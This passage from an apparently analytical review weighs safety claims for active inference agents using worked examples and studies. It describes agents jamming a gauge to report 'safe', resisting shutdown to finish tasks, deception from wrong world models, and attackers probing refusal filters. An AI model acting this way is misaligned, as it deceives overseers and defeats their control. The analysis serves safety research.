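β controls how strongly the agent prefers states with higher rewards. If three states have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, then β = 1 gives them preferred probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, while β = 10 gives the best state a probability above 0.9999. The paper proves that as β grows without limit, any sequence of actions that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward, provided the agent knows how the world works and infers exactly.

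Whether an active inference agent has bounded goals depends on how sharply peaked C, its preference distribution, is made by the designer. Prakki's agent has an extreme preference for detailed information, which puts it far towards the maximising end. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* compares soft and hard preferences in simulation, which bears on how agents behave between bounded goals and maximising.

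Wen expects agents to learn a different kind of bound, a limit on their own deliberation. An agent might note that it has spent 15 minutes and a million tokens (the chunks of text that a language model processes) on one puzzle, and move on to the next. This would limit the agent's thinking time without restricting its goals. An agent that stops planning early could settle on a drastic plan that it happened to consider first.

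### Copying what people do

Some participants in online discussions of AI alignment have made a more ambitious argument for target distributions. They argue that an AI that maximises a reward for ending world hunger might kill everyone, because that would also end hunger. They suggest instead recording human decision-makers' actions and the outcomes, then building an agent that reproduces the distributions of both. To improve on human results, developers would shift the preferred outcomes a little, keep the preferred actions the same, see what the new agent does, and repeat.

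Most of the protection here comes from the preferred actions. If people take some drastic action once in a million decisions, an agent that takes it for certain adds ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, to its risk, which will usually deter it. But suppose C gives continued hunger a probability of one in a billion, and only the drastic action would end hunger. Every ordinary action then has a risk of at least 20.7, so the agent does better by taking the drastic one, which adds only 13.8. The proposal is therefore safer with the small shifts its supporters recommend than with ambitious ones.

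Most of the agents described so far have preferences only about outcomes, so they lack this protection. The theory allows for it. For example, the agent model in *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) has a prior over actions as well as preferred observations. It is less clear where the data for such a prior would come from. Much of human problem solving is thinking, which no recording captures, and an agent that invents something new will produce outcomes that appear in no record of human decisions.

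### A spill in the laboratory

In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) point out that reward functions are hard to write and that a poor one leads an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. They say active inference "bypasses this problem" by replacing the reward function with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes. A small example with invented numbers shows why this is too optimistic.

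A laboratory assistant can work fast or carefully, and it may spill something, finish on time or finish late. Its designer first sets its preferences to allow a spill in 1% of runs, then lowers this to 0.01% and adds the difference to "finished".

| | Spill | Finished | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preferences | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Second preferences | 0.0001 | 0.9099 | 0.09 |
| Fast policy, predicted | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
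| Careful policy, predicted | 0.005 | 0.695 | 0.30 |

Assume that the assistant can see exactly what happened, so there is no ambiguity and expected free energy equals risk. Under the first preferences, the fast policy's risk is

0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.90) ≈ 0.132

The same sum for the careful policy is 0.178, so the assistant works fast, even though it correctly predicts a spill in one run out of 20, five times the rate C allows. The careful policy scores worse because it is late more than three times as often as C allows, and the formula weighs excess lateness against excess spills.

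With the second preferences, the agent chooses the careful policy, which now has a risk of 0.194, compared with 0.352 for the fast one. Given these predictions, the choice switches when the preferred probability of a spill falls below about 0.0034. A designer has no obvious way of knowing that 0.01 is too lax and 0.003 is strict enough, and the threshold moves whenever the available policies change. Designers have the same difficulty with rewards. The first preferences were explicit and looked sensible, but the agent still chose badly.

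Now suppose the assistant ignores information gain and scores each policy only by its expected log preference, as a reward maximiser would if its reward for each outcome were the logarithm of that outcome's probability in C. Under the second preferences, the fast policy scores −0.550 and the careful one −0.834, so the assistant again works fast. This scoring rule would favour the careful policy only if the preferred probability of a spill were below about one in five million.

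The two scores differ only by the entropy of the predicted outcomes, which is 0.199 for the fast policy and 0.641 for the careful one. Subtracting these entropies from the costs gives risks of 0.352 and 0.194. The careful policy has the lower risk because its outcome is harder to predict, and an agent choosing only for predictability would pick the fast policy. This result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that active inference is more cautious than reward maximisation.

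The same credit can also favour a more dangerous policy. Suppose the assistant can choose between a perfect policy, which always finishes on time and never spills, and a sloppier one, which finishes on time in 90% of runs, finishes late in 9.8% and spills in 0.2%. Under the second preferences, the perfect policy has a risk of 0.094. The sloppier policy has a risk of only 0.004 because its outcomes lie closer to C, so the assistant chooses it. The reward maximiser would choose the perfect policy.

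Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the identity behind this: information gain equals outcome entropy when observations fully reveal the state. The assistant "learns" more from the careful policy only in the sense that the outcome is less certain beforehand. If it has only one decision to make, it learns the outcome too late to use it.

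In longer tasks, information gain helps correct for a planning shortcut. Wei explains that the standard formula evaluates plans as though the agent will never revise its beliefs along the way, so the preference term alone undervalues information. Wei proves that adding information gain narrows the gap between such an agent and an ideal reward-maximising planner, which accounts for how later observations will improve its choices. Wei also warns that the agent may become "distracted" by collecting information and neglect its task. Designers shouldn't rely on the term to make an agent cautious.

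### Mistakes outside the preferences

The laboratory assistant had a stated preference about spills, but designers will leave out preferences about many other things. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) lets designers state preferences about some variables and omit the rest, which it says amounts to "liking whatever we predict will happen". If designers state no preference about fumes, the objective assigns no added risk to a policy that fills the room with them.

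A flat distribution makes the agent favor uncertain outcomes, so a designer cannot use it to express indifference. Suppose C gives equal probability to a beaker staying on the bench and ending up on the floor. A policy that certainly leaves the beaker on the bench has a risk of ln 2, about 0.69. A policy that tosses a fair coin to decide where the beaker ends up has a risk of zero, so the agent prefers to toss the coin.

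Mistakes in the rest of the model can also lead an agent with good preferences to choose an unsafe policy. For example, the assistant with the stricter preferences might wrongly believe that fast work causes a spill in 0.5% of runs and finishes on time in the other 99.5%. The fast policy's risk would then fall from 0.352 to 0.109, and the assistant would work fast even though C is exactly as its designer intended.

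*Epistemic Traps* (2026) uses game theory to prove a more general result of this kind. An agent with a wrong model of the world can settle into deception or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) as a rational response to what it believes. More training might not remove the behaviour if the model cannot represent the truth. The paper also argues that adjusting the size of rewards does not reliably fix the problem, and recommends designing the agent's internal model so that it cannot represent unsafe beliefs.

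That recommendation suits active inference fairly well, since a designer can directly restrict a generative model that is written out explicitly. But the designer has to know which beliefs are unsafe. In a hybrid, the restriction also has to cover the language model, which has learned many beliefs that nobody wrote down.

### What active inference shares with reinforcement learning

Da Costa and colleagues' result about reinforcement learning, from *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, helps to settle how much safety the formula could provide by itself. They start with any system made of an agent and its environment, and make two main assumptions. The possible histories of the system form a countable list, and a full enough description of the outside world determines what the agent observes and does. From these Da Costa and colleagues derive

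−ln P(a | h) = E(ln P(s | a, h) − ln P(s, o | h))

Here h is the agent's history so far, a is its future actions, s is the path of the outside world and o is the observations. The right-hand side is expected free energy, with P(s, o | h) in the role of preferences. The left-hand side is small when the actions are likely, so whatever the agent is likely to do has a low expected free energy. The proof expands the left-hand side into four terms, two of which cancel because the path of the world already fixes the observations and the actions.

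The "preferences" in this equation are the probabilities of the paths that the system tends to follow. If a reinforcement learning agent reliably spills acid, by this definition it prefers worlds with acid on the bench. Da Costa and colleagues explicitly set aside what the agent represents internally, so the preferences need not be stored anywhere an auditor could inspect.

*Active Inference or Control as Inference* (2020) derives an equivalent formulation of active inference from optimal control, the branch of engineering that computes the best way to steer a system. Wilson and colleagues note that active inference includes classical expected utility maximisation as one part.

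The method closest to active inference is control as inference, which treats reinforcement learning as a probability problem. The designer adds a variable that marks a step as "optimal", with a probability that rises with the reward. The agent then infers which actions are likely, given that every step is optimal. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, put the two methods into common notation and found that they differ mainly in how they encode value. Active inference builds value into the agent's expectations about what it will observe. As a result, it has an information gain term that directs its exploration, while control as inference explores at random.

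Millidge and colleagues conclude that control as inference separates beliefs from preferences more cleanly than the version of active inference they analyse. This is awkward for the safety case, because proponents value active inference for that separation. In control as inference, the model of the world stays accurate and the goal is added separately, whereas in that version of active inference the model itself is biased towards predicting what the agent wants. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) draws the same contrast.

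A biased model can lead an agent into wishful thinking. Control as inference has a version of this problem too. If the agent may revise its beliefs about how the world responds when it assumes success, it acts as though it controlled luck and takes foolish risks. Designers prevent this by holding those beliefs fixed. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend keeping an active inference agent's preferences out of the generative model, in a separate target distribution. People can find and edit the preferences of an agent built this way, but designers can arrange the same thing in control as inference or in ordinary reinforcement learning with a written reward.

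Proponents have a good reply to the equivalence results, which is that equivalent formalisms can still differ in practice. Programmers can make fewer mistakes in one language than in another that expresses the same programs. Similarly, designers who must write a distribution over outcomes may think harder about rare disasters than designers who write a reward, and a floor at zero may discourage extreme plans in practice. The equivalence results don't rule out either effect, but to show one, someone would have to compare what designers actually build.

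### Preferences that the sensors rule out

A designer who writes C over observations faces another constraint, which Champion and colleagues found by asking what such preferences imply about hidden states. Their example has two states and two observations. The states could be a safe sample and an unsafe one, and the observations could be the readings of a poor gauge, which reads "safe" 60% of the time when the sample is safe and 40% when it is unsafe.

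Suppose the designer wants the gauge to read "safe" 80% of the time. The matching preference over states has to satisfy

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.8

where x is the preferred probability that the sample is safe. The solution is x = 2, which leaves −1 for the unsafe state. No probabilities look like that. Even if every sample were safe, the gauge would read "safe" only 60% of the time. With this gauge, the preferred rate of "safe" readings has to lie between 40% and 60% to correspond to any preference about the samples themselves. In general, Champion and colleagues show that designers can choose preferences over observations freely only if each state produces its own unique observation.

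Developers can still build the agent. Champion and colleagues stress that working programs can plan with preferences over states or over observations. The problem lies in relating one kind of preference to the other. The 2024 preprint of *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* describes a dilemma in which modellers must either choose the preferences carefully or give up the theoretical link between different versions of expected free energy. An auditor who reads that an agent prefers "safe" readings 80% of the time can't infer how often it prefers the sample to be safe.

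Preferences over states are always valid, so they are the better choice where designers can write them. In many systems designers can't, because a neural network learns the hidden states, and a single state may mix several things and correspond to nothing a person could name. The only practical option is then to define preferences over observations.

### Tampering with the sensor

The poor gauge also shows why safety researchers worry about preferences over observations. Suppose the agent can jam the gauge so that it always reads "safe", and that its model correctly predicts this effect.

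If the sample is certain to be safe and the gauge is intact, the risk is 0.105 and the ambiguity is 0.673, for a total of 0.778. If the agent jams the gauge, the risk is −ln 0.8, about 0.223, and the ambiguity is zero because a jammed gauge gives perfectly predictable readings. The total is then only 0.223, so the agent jams the gauge, and it would get the same score if the sample were unsafe.

A better gauge wouldn't solve the problem. If the agent has a perfect gauge and knows that the sample is unsafe, leaving the gauge alone guarantees an "unsafe" reading and scores −ln 0.2, about 1.61, while jamming it still scores 0.223. The agent therefore gains most from tampering when the sample is unsafe, which is when people most need an accurate reading. Including jamming in the model also makes the odd preference from the previous example consistent, because an imperfect gauge that worked normally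 half the time and was stuck on "safe" the other half would read "safe" 80% of the time if every sample were safe.

Moving the preferences to hidden states reduces the agent's incentive to jam the gauge, because jamming does not make the sample safe. Some incentive remains because the ambiguity term still favors predictable readings, and in this example jamming lowers that term by 0.673. The designer also needs to specify a preference about the gauge. If C gives a jammed gauge a probability of 0.001, jamming adds 6.9 to the risk, so the agent leaves the gauge alone. This works only for sensors that the designer thought to protect.

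An agent whose model has no state for a broken gauge can't plan to break one, so many of today's small agents are safe from this failure. A hybrid is less likely to be safe, because a language model's training text includes a great deal about faulty gauges. If the language model writes the generative model, it may well include a state for them.

### Correction and shutdown

Wen writes that the drive to minimise surprise "promotes corrigibility", meaning an agent's readiness to let authorised people correct it, change it or shut it down. The claim holds for one kind of correction, which is correcting the agent's beliefs, because an agent that minimises variational free energy revises beliefs that predict its observations badly. If a person reports that the pH is 6, the agent will take this as evidence and update.

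Correcting the agent's preferences is a separate problem. These preferences, denoted C, enter the objective through expected free energy, and designers usually hold them constant. The agent treats an order to stop as another observation, predicts the outcome of obeying, and compares that outcome with C.

If the laboratory assistant with the stricter preferences lets someone switch it off, the test will certainly be late, which has a risk of −ln 0.09, or about 2.41. Carrying on carefully has a risk of 0.194. C contains nothing about survival, but the assistant still has a reason to stay on because it can't finish the test otherwise, which is the simplest form of instrumental convergence.

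Some alignment researchers equate instrumental convergence with minimising expected free energy. This is too strong as a claim about every active inference agent, but their argument applies best to long tasks in open environments, which are what people want hybrids for. The theory sets no limit on how far ahead an agent plans, and one that plans far enough ahead can lower its expected free energy by getting better at predicting the world and carrying out its plans, whatever preferences C contains. An agent that plans only two moves ahead in a maze has no means of improving itself, and any agent has less to gain from doing so when the preferences in C are weak.

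The theory itself adds some pressure against shutdown and correction. Among policies that earn the same reward, the agent that Da Costa and colleagues analysed in 2020 picks those with the widest spread of future states, which they describe as keeping options open. Switching an agent off leaves it very few options. Wen is optimistic about correction but predicts agents that preserve themselves through "conservative updates". In one of Wen's examples, an agent whose colour model has an error of 12% recommends changing it only gradually, to protect its 92% accuracy in detecting shapes. That might be sound engineering advice, but it also means the agent is recommending that it be corrected more slowly.

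A target distribution can reduce the incentive to disable an off switch in advance. Suppose the assistant expects people to use the switch just often enough to make 9% of tests late, the rate C specifies. Leaving the switch alone has a risk of zero, while disabling it would make the assistant finish on time almost always, for a risk of 0.094, so the assistant prefers a working switch. When somebody presses the switch, the assistant plans again, as active inference agents do at every step. Obeying now means certain delay and a risk of 2.41, while ignoring the switch has a risk of 0.094, so the assistant has a strong reason not to obey.

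Alignment researchers use the off-switch game to study when a machine has an incentive to defer to a person. A robot is considering an action that will do a person either 1 unit of good or 1 unit of harm. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being good, acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 0.6 if the person always judges correctly, because they will block the action whenever it is harmful. The robot therefore defers, and it does so because it might be wrong about what the person wants.

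The result depends on that doubt. Suppose the person judges correctly only 90% of the time. Deferring is then worth p − 0.1, where p is the robot's probability that the action is good, and acting at once is worth 2p − 1. The robot does better to defer only while p is below 0.9, the person's accuracy, and above that it acts.

A standard active inference agent is uncertain about the state of the world but not about its preferences, C. It therefore lacks the uncertainty about its objective that produces deference in the off-switch game.

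Proponents can reply that the theory doesn't require a fixed C. Da Costa and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that an agent can learn its target distribution as it learns the rest of its model, by updating a prior. A designer could also make "what the operator wants" a hidden state and let the preferred outcomes depend on it. If the operator pressed the off switch, that would then be evidence that the operator dislikes the current plan, and information gain would give the agent a reason to ask before acting. This is probably the best case for active inference on corrigibility, because the agent already has the machinery for handling uncertainty and the designer only has to apply it to preferences.

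Somebody still has to get this design right. Deference fades as the agent becomes confident, and a confident agent with a bad model of its operator will stop deferring too early. Learning preferences from experience is also dangerous, because an agent that treats frequent observations as preferred ones will drift towards wanting whatever it usually sees. Champion and colleagues also leave open whether learned preferences over observations would be compatible with the agent's sensors.

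*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate objectives, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, doing the task. They are weighted so that success at the task can never make up for disobedience. This approach doesn't depend on doubt about human preferences. The paper proves that, if developers can measure each objective reliably, such an agent is corrigible even when it sees only part of its environment. It suggests, for instance, measuring deference by the probability that a language model assigns to a token that makes it stop.

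The design uses utilities and doesn't need active inference. A hybrid could imitate it by giving disobedience an extremely small probability in C. The probability must be that small because expected free energy adds everything into one score, so a deadline could outweigh a weaker preference. But such a strong preference brings back the pressure to secure the outcome. An agent that puts keeping its off switch within reach above almost everything else may go to great lengths to guard the switch.

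## Experiments with working agents: preferences, question asking and medical advice

The laboratory assistant's calculations assumed it already knew how often each policy leads to a spill. A working agent has to learn this, and until it has, it may favour policies it would otherwise reject. Experiments can reveal such effects, but most relevant experiments measure how well agents do their tasks rather than how safely.

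### Nine squares and four ways to state a goal

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* reports a simulation without a language model. An agent starts in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the bottom right. It observes its position but has to learn what its moves do. Each episode allows four moves, so there are 256 possible policies, six of which reach the goal.

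The experimenters varied the preference distribution C in two ways. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on the goal square, while a soft one spreads it out, with more on the squares near the goal. C also either stays fixed or, with "goal shaping", changes at every step to give the agent a series of intermediate squares to aim for. Ten agents of each of the four kinds trained for 200 episodes.

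Agents with shaping and hard preferences did best, and all ten reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with shaping and soft preferences took longer to learn and still missed the goal occasionally. Without shaping, the share of agents reaching the goal dropped sharply around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes. Soft preferences did slightly better here, with agents on the goal square 15% of the time against 14.2% for hard preferences. If these percentages count steps, the maximum is 20%, because an agent can reach the goal only on the last of five steps. The success rates would then be about 75% and 71%, a difference too small to be strong evidence with ten agents in each group.

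The reason for the drop matters more for safety. When an agent has rarely tried a policy, it predicts that the policy could lead almost anywhere. The risk term scores this vague prediction as closer to C than a confident prediction of the wrong square would be.

Suppose C gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. If the agent is certain it will be on a particular wrong square, the risk is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If it considers all nine squares equally likely, the risk is only about 1.9. Without goal shaping, the same C applies at every step, so a familiar four-step route to the goal has a risk of 4.6 at each of the first three steps and 0.1 at the last, for a total of about 13.9. A policy that could lead anywhere at each step totals 4 × 1.9, or about 7.6, so on risk alone the agent prefers it to the route it knows will reach the goal.

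The paper describes this as an implicit drive to explore. It does no harm in an empty grid, but in a laboratory the untried policy might ruin the sample, so the effect weakens the claim that the risk term makes agents cautious. As a partial safeguard, these agents combined expected free energy with a second score, based on variational free energy, which penalises unfamiliar policies. Some failing policies still ranked above successful ones.

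Most agents still reached the goal because they compared moves by adding up the probabilities of all the policies that recommended each one, and the six good policies together usually outweighed the bad ones. An auditor who looked only at the top-ranked policy would sometimes have found a plan that fails, even though the agent's next move was right. To interpret these agents correctly, an auditor needs to know how they choose moves as well as what their beliefs are.

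The experiment measured only task success, since the grid contained nothing to damage. The agents without shaping learned more about their surroundings and found all six routes. The paper suggests they might cope better if something blocked a route, but it does not test this.

### Catching a ball

The pong-like game from Kaul and colleagues better shows the problems such agents can now handle. A ball falls, and the agent moves a bat to meet it. Fifteen continuous numbers describe the state of the game, which changes 60 times a second. In the hardest version, the ball falls at an angle and at an unknown speed, and the agent's readings are noisy. The agent's preferences (C) cover only contact between bat and ball.

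Kaul and colleagues ran more than 10,000 simulations and compared the active inference agent with a simple controller that calculates where the ball will land and moves there. The controller's catch rate fell as the game became harder and noisier. The active inference agent did better, provided it sampled enough plans and looked far enough ahead. With 300 candidate plans of 100 steps each, a single attempt to catch the ball required about 4.5 million passes through the agent's model.

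This comparison doesn't show that active inference caused the agent's advantage over the controller. In the main runs, which left out information gain, the agent was effectively a reward maximiser. Its advantage may come from simulating many possible futures, which other planners can do too. In a separate test with information gain, an unknown amount of friction slowed the bat. The agent's estimate of the friction rose from 0.25 towards the true value of 0.35, but there was no matching run without information gain.

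Another version of the agent is more informative about hybrids because it used a neural network to read the screen. With clean images of 16 by 16 pixels, this agent caught 83% of the balls in the hardest version of the game. When black and white specks corrupted 5% of the image, it caught 10%. The network had been trained on images with at most 0.5% noise. The planning method was the same in both cases, but the noise made the network's readings inaccurate. A hybrid could fail in the same way if its language model turned messages into inaccurate observations. This experiment also measured only task success.

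### When a question is worth its cost

Asking before acting is one of the most plausible ways for a hybrid to be safer. The rule from Dutta and colleagues that compares information with cost treats all answers as equally welcome, so it ranks questions by how much uncertainty they remove and ignores what is at stake. They also prove a more general rule, under which the agent should ask if

R(q) − E(R(q′)) > λ c(a)

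Here q is the agent's current belief and q′ is its belief after hearing the answer. R is the expected loss from the best decision available under a given belief, and E averages over the possible answers. The left-hand side is therefore how much the answer should improve the decision. The right-hand side is the weighted cost of asking, as in the simpler rule.

In an invented example, a user tells an assistant to clear out an old folder and write a report. The assistant thinks there is a 5% chance that the folder holds the only copy of some data. Deleting the only copy would be a loss of 100, and keeping a folder that has a backup would be a loss of 2. The expected loss is 5 for deleting and 1.9 for keeping, so the assistant should keep the folder if it doesn't ask. A reliable answer about whether there is a backup would reduce the expected loss to zero, so the answer is worth 1.9.

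The assistant also doesn't know whether the user wants the report as bullet points or paragraphs. It considers them equally likely, and a wrong guess would lose only 0.1, so asking is worth 0.05. Yet the formatting question would provide more information than the question about the folder, 0.69 against 0.20.

The general rule lets an agent stop to ask about an unlikely disaster without a specific instruction to do so, but whether it asks depends on the probabilities and losses it uses. If the assistant put the chance that it was deleting the only copy at 0.1%, deleting would have an expected loss of 0.1, and it would go ahead whenever asking had a higher expected loss. It would also go ahead if nobody had included lost data among the losses. The rule also treats the user as a source of facts, with no special authority. If a quick search of the backups would settle the matter, the assistant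 has no reason to consult the user.

Dutta and colleagues state that active inference is not categorically different from reinforcement learning. They show that a reward that includes an information bonus and a penalty for ambiguity matches expected free energy apart from constants and signs.

### Language models as questioners

Dutta and colleagues built a version of Twenty Questions to test how well language models choose questions unaided. The computer picks a hidden item from a table, and the model asks about one listed attribute at a time. Some tables contain 25 or 100 places, cars or animals with yes-or-no attributes. Others contain 100, 200 or 300 abstract objects with eight attributes, such as colour and shape, each with up to five possible values.

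Answers are always true and every item is equally likely at the start, so the correct belief state is simply the list of items that still fit. If a model asks whether one of 25 places is coastal and the answer is no, nine places might remain, each with a probability of 1/9. Dutta and colleagues could also calculate the best possible questioning strategy by working backwards from small sets of items to larger ones. (With 25 items, even ideal yes-or-no questions take about 4.7 turns on average.)

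The researchers tested seven models, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. The models made steady progress but asked more questions than the optimal strategy needed. The paper shows the size of the gaps only in graphs.

The models chose their own questions without an active inference layer, so the experiment shows that such a layer might help, but not that it would. Always picking the most informative next question isn't optimal over a whole game. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier and had no tools. A model that could run code might filter the table exactly and compute a good strategy by itself.

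A smaller experiment did combine a language model with a scoring rule, which chose the questions to ask. GPT-4o had to write product descriptions for a simulated user who wanted a particular tone, length and format but hadn't said which. Before each description, the agent could ask about these three choices, using progressively more tokens per question. It picked the question with the most remaining uncertainty per token, weighted by importance, and stopped when no question scored highly enough. On 24 new tasks, nine descriptions passed an automatic check, compared with one when the agent asked nothing. Asking questions raised average token use from about 112 to 219.

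The designers had set the importance weights by hand, with format highest and tone lowest, and the check ignored tone. So the agent did well partly because people had told it roughly what mattered. It could also ask two questions, enough to settle both style choices that the check covered, but 15 descriptions still failed. Most of these failures probably came from GPT-4o's writing rather than from the agent misjudging what the user wanted.

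Neither experiment measured safety, though Dutta and colleagues do discuss misuse. An agent that is good at asking questions is also good at extracting private details. An attacker who probes a system's defences can use the same method, choosing each message a to maximise

E(V) + λ I(Ξ; Z)

V is 1 if the message succeeds and 0 if it fails. Ξ stands for what the attacker doesn't know about the defences, and Z for what the attacker sees in reply. A message that fails can still be worthwhile if the refusal reveals which filter caught it.

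One defence Dutta and colleagues propose is to make all refusals alike, so that they reveal nothing. Another is to reward the agent for learning about its task and penalise it for learning sensitive facts. This suits active inference well, because the designer can write the two kinds of information as separate terms. Dutta and colleagues did not test any attacks or defences.

### Counselling simulated clients

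PUMA, the counselling agent built by Luo and colleagues, has a harder task, because the hidden state it must infer is another person's readiness to change. It practises motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. In the main test, simulated clients began with no intention of changing, and PUMA had up to 20 turns to move them to the point of preparing to act. Luo and colleagues compared it with five other automated counsellors, all running on the same small language models.

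With the model Qwen3-8B, 75.9% of PUMA's clients reached the preparation stage, against 52% for DIIR, the best of the rivals. With Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 83% and 59%. Luo and colleagues also removed parts of PUMA to see which ones mattered:

| Counsellor (Qwen3-8B) | Average stages gained, out of 2 | Clients who reached preparation |
|---|---|---|
| DIIR | 1.07 | 52.0% |
| PUMA without world model or planning | 1.35 | 55.2% |
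| PUMA without expected free energy | 1.41 | 62.1% |
| PUMA without belief tracking | 1.41 | 62.1% |
| PUMA without world model as planner input | 1.45 | 62.1% |
| Full PUMA | 1.62 | 75.9% |

Proponents need evidence that performance falls when expected free energy is removed, and this result is weak evidence of that. The percentages fit a test with 29 clients, which would mean that 22 reached preparation with the full system and 18 without expected free energy, a difference that could easily be chance. Removing belief tracking had exactly the same effect, so the results don't show that the scoring rule contributes more than belief tracking does.

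It is also unclear how much expected free energy PUMA computes. The published prompt for choosing a move contains questions about what the language model still needs to learn about the client and which action would best advance the client towards change. It also includes instructions to avoid repetition and return only the name of an action. The settings list weights of 0.4 for exploring and 0.6 for pursuing the goal, but the prompt contains no scores to weight. Removing this step may mostly test whether reminding a language model to explore helps.

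PUMA's beliefs were only moderately accurate, and an overseer who read them would have found the wrong current state for the client about a third of the time. In annotated counselling sessions, PUMA identified the client's current stage 68.9% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a language model that read the conversation in one long prompt. Luo and colleagues also tested it on 133 real transcripts, where it judged whether a client was talking in favour of change, against it or neither. It was right 63.9% of the time, slightly ahead of the 60.2% scored by a model four times its size with a long prompt. It had a larger advantage in predicting the client's next state, at 53.2% against 43%.

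The simulated clients were also easier to satisfy than real people. A client began to consider changing once the counsellor's remarks were similar enough to 30% of the key sentences in the client's profile. A counsellor could therefore succeed by mentioning the right topics. Luo and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of clinical benefit.

None of the measures counted harm, and none of them assessed medical accuracy. In one conversation, PUMA told a parent that inhalers are generally safe when used as prescribed, and the parent's readiness went up. The claim is reasonable, but a false reassurance might have raised readiness just as much. The closest measure to safety was a rating of whether the counsellor left choices to the client. PUMA scored 4.66 out of 5 and real counsellors 4.00, but another language model gave the ratings.

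PUMA's preferred outcome is a change in a person's mind. A client in counselling wants that change, but an agent with different preferences (C) could use the same method to sell things or win votes. Da Costa and colleagues warn that a good model of people also makes it easier to manipulate them, which applies directly here.

### Advice on insomnia

In the remaining study, human experts did judge the answers, on a scale that included harm. In *An Active Inference Strategy for Prompting Reliable Responses from Large Language Models*, Shusterman, Waters and colleagues (2024) tested a "virtual sleep coach" for people in cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia. One copy of the language model LLaMA 2 plays the therapist and drafts an answer using treatment manuals. A second copy plays the supervisor and either approves the draft or writes a replacement. The patient sees only the final version.

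Two clinical psychologists wrote 100 typical patient questions. For each question, the experts rated three answers without knowing their source: the coach's answer, a good answer written by a therapist, and a deliberately bad answer also written by a therapist. The scale ran from 1 to 5, where 1 meant potentially harmful, 2 meant inappropriate or irrelevant, and 5 meant consistent with expert therapy.

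| Source of answer | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep coach | 4.33 | 0.88 |
| Therapist, good answer | 4.07 | 0.83 |
| Therapist, deliberately bad answer | 1.85 | 0.92 |

The coach's lead over the therapists was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). But its answers were much longer, averaging 420 characters against the therapists' 244. Once Shusterman and colleagues controlled for length, the lead disappeared (p = 0.895). This suggests the coach's answers were about as good as the therapists' short written ones.

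The experts rated very few of the coach's answers as inappropriate, which is some evidence of safety. But a mean rating is weak evidence about rare dangers. Even if none of the 100 answers had been harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 3%. The questions were ordinary ones about sleep diaries, relaxation and worry, so the study can't show how the coach would respond to a patient in crisis or to someone trying to mislead it. Only one expert rated each answer, so the study can't show how much experts would agree.

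The connection with active inference is only an analogy. Shusterman and colleagues compare the therapist's draft to a prediction by the brain and the supervisor's review to error correction. But in active inference, the correction comes from new observations of the world, while the supervisor is the same language model with different instructions, reading the same question and the same manuals. The coach has no belief state or preference distribution, and it never calculates expected free energy.

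It is also impossible to tell how much the supervisor contributed, because the study had no version without one. The good ratings could be due to the manuals, the language model or the longer answers. In one example, a patient asks how to stop worrying. The therapist's draft recommends leaving the bedroom and hiding the clock, and the supervisor replaces this with advice on challenging negative thoughts and setting aside a "worry time", which looks like an improvement. The experts could have rated the drafts as well, since the system logs them. That comparison was worth making because Shusterman and colleagues themselves cite research on planning in which a model's self-criticism made results worse.

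*npj Digital Medicine* published the study in 2025. Luo and colleagues cite it as an example of active inference in systems that talk to people. PUMA goes further by keeping an explicit belief about the person, but it lacks the sleep coach's best feature, blind rating by human experts on a scale that includes harm.

### The missing ablation

None of these three studies of language models tested whether an agent violates constraints, accepts correction or resists attack. They also did not isolate the contribution of active inference. That requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system and keeps the rest the same.

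Dutta and colleagues ran an experiment on choosing instructions for a language model. The agent had six sets of instructions for answering school science questions and kept a belief about how accurate GPT-4o was with each. The experiment compared five selection rules, including a version of expected free energy, using the same starting beliefs and the same questions. Expected free energy was among the rules under which the agent learned most in the early trials, but the researchers don't claim that it found better instructions in the end. The design is right for testing safety claims, although nothing dangerous could happen in this experiment.

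A safety version would give the same language model, tools, information and computing budget to four agents:

- **Language model alone:** the preferences in C are part of its prompt.
- **Written planning:** the language model also writes a plan and checks it against C before acting.
- **Reward planner:** ordinary code keeps the belief state and chooses the policy with the highest expected log preference.
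- **Active inference:** the same code chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy.

If written planning were safer than the language model alone, the gain would come from planning in general. If the reward planner were safer than written planning, the further gain would come from tracking beliefs and using a separate solver. Only an advantage of active inference over the reward planner would support expected free energy, and even then a reinforcement learning engineer could get the same result by adding an information bonus of the right size.

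The tasks would need opportunities for the agent to go wrong, such as hazards that C leaves out, an operator who interrupts, and web pages with hostile instructions. In some tasks, the two formulas should also give different results, as in the choice between a laboratory policy that never spills and a sloppier one that lies closer to C.

Such an experiment would need about 2,300 runs of each agent to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful actions from 2% of runs to 1%.

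## Tests of language models: do written beliefs and preferences govern action?

### The opacity objection

Putting a language model inside an active inference agent doesn't make the model's workings easier to understand. Critics argue that a readable belief helps an overseer only if it drives the agent's choice. If a lab assistant writes "the sample is probably acidic" but would have added base anyway, reading the sentence doesn't help anyone predict or prevent the next mistake.

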